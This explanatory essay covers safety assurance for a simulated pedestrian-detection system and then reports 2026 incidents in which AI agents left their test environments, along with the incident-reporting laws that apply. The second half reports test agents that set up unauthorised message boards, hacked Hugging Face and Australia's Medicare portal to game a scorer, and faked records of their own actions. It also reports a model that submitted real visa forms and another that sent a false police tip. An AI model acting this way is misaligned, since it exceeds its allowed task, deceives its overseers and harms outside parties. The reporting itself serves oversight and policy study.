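The team took the 93% detection target from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it was adequate for SMIRK. The saw's target was based on a decision about how many injuries were tolerable. Nobody derived SMIRK's target this way, so meeting it shows that the detector is good but doesn't show how many deaths would result from using it.

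### Data in place of a specification

Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian, the way an engineer can specify exactly when a light beam should stop a saw. Borg and colleagues specified the training and test data instead. The images had to be complete, balanced, accurately labelled and relevant to the roads where SMIRK operates. For example, the data had to include people standing still and running, seen from all angles and at distances from 10 to 100 metres. The box marking each pedestrian could be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

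The simulator had eight human figures. Each walked or ran through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and starting points, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios tested for ghost braking by sending spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders across the road.

The team compared the mix of pedestrian figures with pedestrian deaths in Sweden. Men made up 50% of the data and 57% of the deaths, women 37.5% and 31%, and children 12.5% and 12%. The team included a higher share of women to avoid bias against them. But the balance of the whole collection is a poor guide to what the detector learned, because the team used different figures for training and testing. The detector trained on two men and one woman, all in casual or business clothes. The final test used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

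This separation made the test much harder than one with familiar figures. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the final test on images that nobody had used during development.

### The monitor and the construction worker

The second network is an *out-of-distribution monitor*, which is meant to detect images unlike the training data. It compresses the part of the image around the supposed pedestrian by about 97% and then rebuilds it. It was trained to do this on the training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a fixed threshold, SMIRK permanently rejects the object.

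The table shows the results of the final test.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

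The figures in the first two rows use all images as the denominator, including a few without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% on its own and 98.0% with the monitor.

Without the monitor, SMIRK exceeded its limit on false detections. With it, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid, but the number of images in which it missed a pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. About 92% of the extra misses were of the construction worker, someone whose job may require standing in the road. SMIRK missed the worker in 54 images without the monitor and 2,600 with it, probably because the worker's clothes did not resemble anything in the training data. For the businesswoman, the number rose only from 74 to 87.

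Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the requirement in the last row of the table. As written, it allows at most 1% of five-image runs to contain more than one miss. The test allowed 3%, so SMIRK with its monitor passed with a failure rate of 2.3%, even though that exceeds the requirement's limit.

SMIRK with its monitor also missed pedestrians in 22% of images where they were partly hidden because they were entering or leaving the camera's view. This is hard to see in an average over all images, because only 1,031 of more than 200,000 showed such a pedestrian.

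The team then tested the whole system. Six features of a scenario, such as the pedestrian's speed and direction, could combine in 2,430 ways. The team chose 25 scenarios intended to cover every pair of feature values at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, someone 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly slowed the car before it hit them. The detector had worked perfectly in both cases, but the car had too little room to stop. SMIRK also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with small random changes, and it never braked for a shape.

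Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they did not systematically study which parts of its safety case would hold in one. The simulator contained only what the team put in it, so SMIRK was never tested on the dogs, signs and plastic bags of a real road. Its radar signals were crude, and the monitor was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. Even for a simulated car, the industrial partners were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability. The team therefore removed most of the record of which partner had done what, which makes the safety case less useful for holding anyone to account.

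### One row of a failure analysis

*Failure modes and effects analysis* is one of the conventional techniques that Skoglund and colleagues consider suitable for AI, with some adaptation. Engineers ask how each part of a system could fail, what would happen and what to do about it. They score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

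Each failure has one row in a wide table. The row below, for SMIRK, is shown vertically. The failure and its effects follow from the published design and results, while the proposed action and the scores are illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Out-of-distribution monitor |
| Function | Reject images unlike the training data |
| Failure mode | Rejects a real pedestrian |
| Possible cause | No work clothes in the training images |
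| Effect on SMIRK | Ignores the pedestrian for the rest of the approach |
| Effect on the car | No automatic braking |
| Existing safeguard | The driver |
| Severity, likelihood, difficulty of detection | 10, 6, 4 (product 240) |
| Action | Train on more kinds of clothing, and set a separate limit on misses for each |
| Scores after action | 10, 3, 2 (product 60) |

The action leaves severity at 10 because a collision would be just as deadly. It makes the failure rarer and the next test more likely to reveal it.

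The product is a crude guide, because a rare but fatal failure scored 10, 3 and 2 gets 60, the same as a nuisance scored 3, 4 and 5. In 2019, the car industry's handbook replaced the product with a priority table that gives most weight to severity. The row is more useful than the score, because it records that somebody thought of the failure and was responsible for acting on it.

Raji and colleagues recommend that AI companies do a version of this analysis before deployment that also estimates how often parts fail and how many of those failures the system would detect itself. Engineers can make such estimates for a relay, but they have little to base them on for a neural network when pedestrians wear a new kind of clothing.

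### Thirty million hours

If nobody can calculate a failure rate from the parts, the obvious alternative is to run the whole system and count failures. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below r, testers need enough hours that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives rT = 3.0, so they need about 3/r hours without a failure.

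Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 3 × 10⁷ hours of driving without a failure, or about 3,400 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need nearly three and a half years. If they had one failure, the test would have to last about 58% longer, for a total of 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

The same rule applies to miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

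SMIRK's tests were far smaller. It braked in all 50 simulated runs with a pedestrian, including repeats. By the same rule, this result is consistent with failure in up to 6% of such encounters, even if the runs were a fair sample of real ones. The 158,066 test images within 80 metres do not make up for the small number of runs, because images from the same approach are not independent. If they were, a system that missed 3.2% of images would miss five in a row only about once in 30 million tries. But SMIRK does not reconsider an object it has rejected, so if it wrongly rejects a person once, it keeps missing that person in later images.

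### Getting by with less evidence

Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety by driving alone the "approval trap". BMW escaped it partly through redundancy. In a simplified example, three different sensors look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two agree. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses nobody, the second misses one person and the third misses two. The estimated chances of a miss are about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002 (the calculation adds a little to each count, because a sensor with no misses so far isn't perfect). If the sensors fail independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian with probability

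p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is about one encounter in 90,000. Testing the complete system without looking inside would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so the design reduces the evidence needed by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If some condition, such as heavy spray, blinds all three in one of every 10,000 encounters, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate. A thousand encounters would probably not include such a case, so engineers have to look deliberately for shared causes of failure.

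A simple monitor can also guard a complicated model. Skoglund and colleagues describe a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. An error could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a fire, so a conventional circuit measures voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. Engineers can build and test this circuit to a high grade because it is simple. But Skoglund and colleagues point out that the network is free of safety requirements only if the monitor can catch all its dangerous failures. SMIRK lacks this advantage because its main monitor is another neural network, which can itself miss errors, and no simple measurement like temperature can reveal that a pedestrian has been missed.

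Testers can also count encounters instead of hours. Suppose a driver needs the emergency brake once in 10,000 hours, and one failure to brake in ten million hours is acceptable. The acceptable failure rate is then one in 1,000 encounters, which testers can demonstrate with 3,000 successful encounters rather than 30 million hours. Testers can stage that many encounters, though they have to make them representative. They still have to count hours for ghost braking, because it could happen at any moment of an ordinary drive.

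The target is easier to meet when the driver is paying attention. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with a limit on steering force, which prevents swerves too violent for a driver to correct. Because the driver can handle the remaining failures, one failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and 3,000 hours of driving without a failure can demonstrate that rate. In a Level 3 car the driver may be looking at a phone, so BMW could not rely on this argument, but it could restrict where the system works. Narrower conditions don't change the 3/r rule, but they make the test more representative, and crashes at 60 km/h in a traffic jam are less deadly.

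Finally, a large fleet accumulates miles quickly. Waymo's recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 robotaxis. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 20 months. That much driving can reveal problems too rare to show up on a test track, but only after the cars have driven those miles among the public.

Software updates complicate this approach. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular task) changes its behaviour and so makes earlier validation obsolete. On a strict reading, a company that retrains its model every month can never collect 20 months of evidence about one version. Miles from the previous version still provide some evidence if the change was small, but the company has to show that it was. Ullrich and colleagues don't think such complex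 systems can be formally proven safe at this stage, so the evidence will have to come from data.

### Scanners, benefits and job applicants

Raji and colleagues use "functional safety" more loosely than engineers do. They mean that a system can go into use without working well, and that the resulting harm is worth preventing. They suggest ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and the comparable standards used for aircraft and weapons as templates for the AI industry.

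The templates fit some of the products in earlier sections quite well. A weapon scanner is a protective system with a clear demand (someone carrying a weapon) and a clear safe state (that person is stopped for a search). Evolv's scanner missed 42% of large knives in one small test, while even the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508 allows a protective function to fail in no more than 10% of demands. Epic's sepsis alarm would also exceed that limit at the usual settings. But doctors and nurses watch for sepsis too, much as a driver using SMIRK still watches the road, whereas a school that relies on a scanner alone has no such backup.

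Hiring tools and fraud detectors are not protective systems, and the first difficulty in applying functional-safety standards to them is finding a safe state to fall back on when they fail. Stopping a saw's blade when its controls fail hurts nobody, though a car has no perfect safe state, since a sudden stop on a motorway can kill. A hiring tool has no neutral option, because rejecting or accepting an applicant denies somebody the job. Michigan's benefits office had a better option, which was to keep paying claimants until a person had checked the evidence against them. It would have paid some cheats for longer, but it could have tried to recover that money, whereas it could not restore the homes that innocent people lost.

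The second difficulty is the specification. SMIRK's engineers could not define a pedestrian in code, but the simulator recorded exactly where each one was, so they could count the detector's errors. An employer has no record of how the people it rejected would have performed, and its managers may disagree about the ones it hired. A data specification modelled on SMIRK's could require accurate labels, but it would not give the employer a way to produce them.

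General-purpose AI models pose a more basic problem, because hazard analysis starts from a defined use. A hospital can list what might go wrong when an AI scribe writes medical notes. The developer of the underlying model can't do this for every customer, since the same model may also be writing legal letters and controlling a web browser. The hospital can take responsibility for the analysis, but may have to repeat its tests if the developer changes the model.

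### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Some safety engineers think the standards are too narrow even for machines. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen even though every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999. As its legs unfolded, they jolted sensors meant to detect touchdown. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Making the sensors or the computer more reliable would not have helped.

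Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, including control by managers and regulators. Analysts using her method, *system-theoretic process analysis*, start with the losses to prevent and map who controls what and what feedback they get. They then ask whether it would be dangerous to omit each action, take it wrongly, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.

An analyst applying the method to Michigan's fraud detector would examine the decision to impose a penalty. A penalty is dangerous if the claimant is innocent or has not yet had a chance to respond. The agency needed feedback to notice either mistake, but no human checked the computer's conclusions, and appeals corrected errors only after the damage was done. A failure analysis of the software might have found faulty records or rules, but it could easily have missed the lack of a human check, because that was not a defect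 in the software.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe argues that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that the analysis has to include the people the system affects and the institutions that use it. This approach suits a benefits office better than an integrity level does, but it requires much more work and gives an agency no numerical threshold for deciding when it has done enough.

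Leveson is sceptical of safety cases, too. People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she wants engineers to try to show that it is unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The change from 1% to 3% in SMIRK's test is a much smaller lapse, and readers can find it because Borg and colleagues published both figures.

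The methods can be used outside traditional engineering. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning in industry about failure modes and effects analysis and Leveson's method. They concluded that either method could give structure to companies' often haphazard search for social and ethical risks. But the interviews suggested that the methods would be hard to fit into an industry used to releasing products quickly. The study collected first reactions, so it can't show whether the analysis would have prevented any harm.

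*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. These systems have no fixed set of training images to specify, so engineers write a plan for training and testing instead. In the paper's example, a small delivery vehicle must reach its goal at least 60% of the time and spend no more than 20 time steps in dangerous areas. The 20-step limit comes from a hazard analysis, which found that longer exposure could damage the goods.

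A benefits agency could adopt much of this procedure without claiming a failure rate per hour. It could list false accusations and missed fraud as hazards, set a limit for each, test the system on cases its builders had not seen, and have the testing done by people who did not build it. In Europe, the harmonised standards for the AI Act could specify these steps for high-risk systems. An agency could also make publication of the test results a condition of the software contract.

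## AI agents that left their test environments: incident-reporting laws in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was one of several cases that year in which agents acted on real systems that had nothing to do with their tasks. California and the European Union already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it is doubtful whether their definitions of a serious incident covered any of these cases.

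### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

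The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

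The attack began on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Both companies published accounts of it. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

### Medicare, visa forms and a police tip

The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened earlier but became known later. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

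OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed the message the next afternoon. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

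Anthropic's cases involved no hacking. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department received 20 incomplete applications this way and processed none. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

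| Incident | Date | Discovered | Affected body told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 13 July | Had noticed by 13 July | By late July; both companies published accounts |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | By 8 October | 8 October | 9 October, by Anthropic |
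| Police tip | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October, by Anthropic |

Anthropic's public report did not name the affected systems. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) attributes the visa dates to a State Department official.

These are unlikely to be the only cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

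### Capable systems that did not work

Most of the products in earlier sections failed because they did not work well enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare were very good at hacking, but they did not do the tasks their operators had set.

These incidents still fit the definition of a functionality failure, because a system can fail by not doing what its intended use requires, even if its developer has broken no promise to customers. OpenAI had broken no such promise with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was a research model it did not intend to sell. But an agent filling in a practice form has to leave the real one alone, and an agent researching medical spending has to use data that the researcher is allowed to see.

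An ordinary accuracy test could miss this kind of failure or even reward it. If a test had checked only whether the agent found the spending figures, hacking the portal might have raised its score. To catch this, testers would also have to check what the agent did along the way, including on systems outside the test.

The test environments failed too. OpenAI's agents could communicate because they all installed software from the same internal store, which did not keep their activity separate. Anthropic's model could reach a live government website. These are familiar engineering failures, and fixing them would help even if nobody knew how to make the models behave better.

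### Was the fear of losing control premature?

The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the 2022 view of Raji and colleagues, who called the fear of losing control of AI premature and grouped it with criticism that relies on hype. Hundreds of agents coordinated for days on a project that nobody had given them. Some joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of the agents' own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although the fakes they found were all small experiments.

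Agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta have also gained access to outside systems. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

Part of the older argument still holds. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to get a passing score, and there is no sign that they sought lasting power over anyone. Broken test questions contributed to the attack, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. None of the four incidents is known to have injured anyone, while Michigan's much simpler fraud detector falsely accused about 40,000 people. Legislators who worry only about rogue agents could easily overlook another failure like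 Michigan's.

Raji and colleagues also wanted people to check whether a system works before debating its wider effects. For an agent, that check now has to cover whether it stays within its task. People who fear losing control of AI and people concerned about broken products therefore have reason to run some of the same tests.

### California's threshold

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes it as the first state law of its kind.

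A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
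- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

None of the four 2026 incidents caused the harm that the first three categories require. The fourth category comes closest to covering the Hugging Face attack, because some agents faked parts of their own records and ExploitGym was not designed to provoke that. But the deception would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

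Legislators had narrowed the bill's definition of an incident before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The changes followed lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A harm requirement reduces the number of trivial reports, but it also means that the state may not officially learn of a loss of control until after somebody has been hurt.

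State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader 2024 bill, which also required outside auditors. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that after the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it.

SB 53 is meant partly to gather evidence for future laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks while giving the government ways to check their claims, and says California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack was among the best-documented AI incidents of the year, but SB 53 did not require a report on it.

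### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta write that both laws set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, at 72 hours, but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. They conclude that no agent breakout so far has clearly met that definition. The new laws would therefore bring faster reports of the same narrow class of events.

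If the Medicare breach had counted as a reportable incident and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed Australia. But 54 days had already passed since the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery does not make a company look for incidents sooner, so a law would also have to require monitoring.

The state laws also leave out developers of less powerful models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting of incidents with other models and agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) that adapted its strategy as it spread. Large AI companies would not necessarily know if somebody released such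 a worm.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025 and is separate from the Article 73 rules for high-risk systems. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

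OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents of this kind may not be.

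The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began an inquiry. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was still planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. OpenAI could point out that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on its research model. The exemption would be harder to apply to the remaining 5% or so, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to the public.

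### Control incidents and near misses

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies had to disclose incidents and remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

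A week later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the government's most detailed advice on securing test environments.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so breaks its operator's limits on the task or weakens human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agent's actions count as instructed, so the definition excludes them. A *near miss* is an event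 that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The definition in SB 53 depends mostly on the harm done, while the federal one depends on whether an agent crossed a limit. All four 2026 incidents would probably qualify as control incidents, although Anthropic might argue that a single false tip was not "significant".

The federal definitions could also cover events before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and on 26 June a model gained administrator access to the shared software store. OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had noticed and acted on these events at the time.

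*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) outlines the ten recommended practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several address what went wrong at OpenAI. Companies should limit communication between agents to intended channels, restrict agents' network access to approved addresses where possible, and assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws. After an incident, companies should preserve the evidence and verify that their containment works before restarting the agents. The reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

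Companies can ignore all of this without breaking any law. The guidance also lets them set their own severity criteria for incidents, so two companies could treat the same event differently. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, according to its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Hoefer reports that the Super Intelligence Force has put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

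### Six days at OpenAI

Much of what is publicly known about the agents' behaviour comes from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Wijk and Cotra of METR carried it out with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the message board. The investigators also questioned nine of the company's researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because many of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available.

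The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. These agents made errors that the investigators were sometimes slow to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and their analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

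According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a thorough investigation would require, among other things, being able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, which the company had deactivated, and they did not study how the behaviour had arisen in training. One OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why so many joined in, but the investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope.

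OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed any important removals. The investigation did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. It describes in detail what the agents did and explains quite well why they did it, but it does not show whether they would do it again. The NTSB's investigation of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe took 20 months and examined how the company ran its tests as well as what the car did.

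### Seven recommendations

The think tank GovAI found that existing laws would not have ensured even this much. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) makes seven recommendations. The second column of the table shows how each applies to the incidents above.

| Recommendation | Why it matters here |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May |
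| Include training, evaluation and internal use | All four incidents happened in testing or internal use |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator | Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Most of METR's transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity |
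| Test safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia after documenting the breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | METR could not assess OpenAI's planned fixes |

The first two recommendations would make the biggest difference to what regulators hear about, but they could produce an overwhelming number of reports. A company that reviews billions of runs may find thousands in which an agent tried something it shouldn't have. A law could require individual reports of serious near misses and periodic totals for the rest, but this would need a common severity scale, which the federal guidance lacks.

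### Candour and liability

As McGregor warned, an honest incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that regulators, prosecutors and people suing the company could all use it. Fischer and Presta think prosecution for hacking is unlikely, because the main US computer-crime law requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access. Lawsuits don't necessarily require such proof.

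On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. By then OpenAI had published its own technical report and shown METR its agents' reasoning. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to reveal less. METR's investigators write that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions.

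A *safe harbour* would protect companies from some legal consequences if they reported incidents promptly and honestly. The Super Intelligence Force has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such a limit would not stop a state or a victim from suing, so it might not reassure a company in OpenAI's position. Extending the protection to all lawsuits would reassure companies, but it would deny compensation to the people and organisations their agents harmed.

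A narrower version could protect only the report itself, as with the NTSB's accident reports, and only if the company filed it quickly. A limit of 15 days from discovery would have given OpenAI a reason to tell Australia about the Medicare breach by 27 August.

Lawsuits can also uncover facts that a voluntary investigation leaves out. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards under its agreement with the company, and California's case is about those safeguards. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents about them that no reporting law required OpenAI to hand over.
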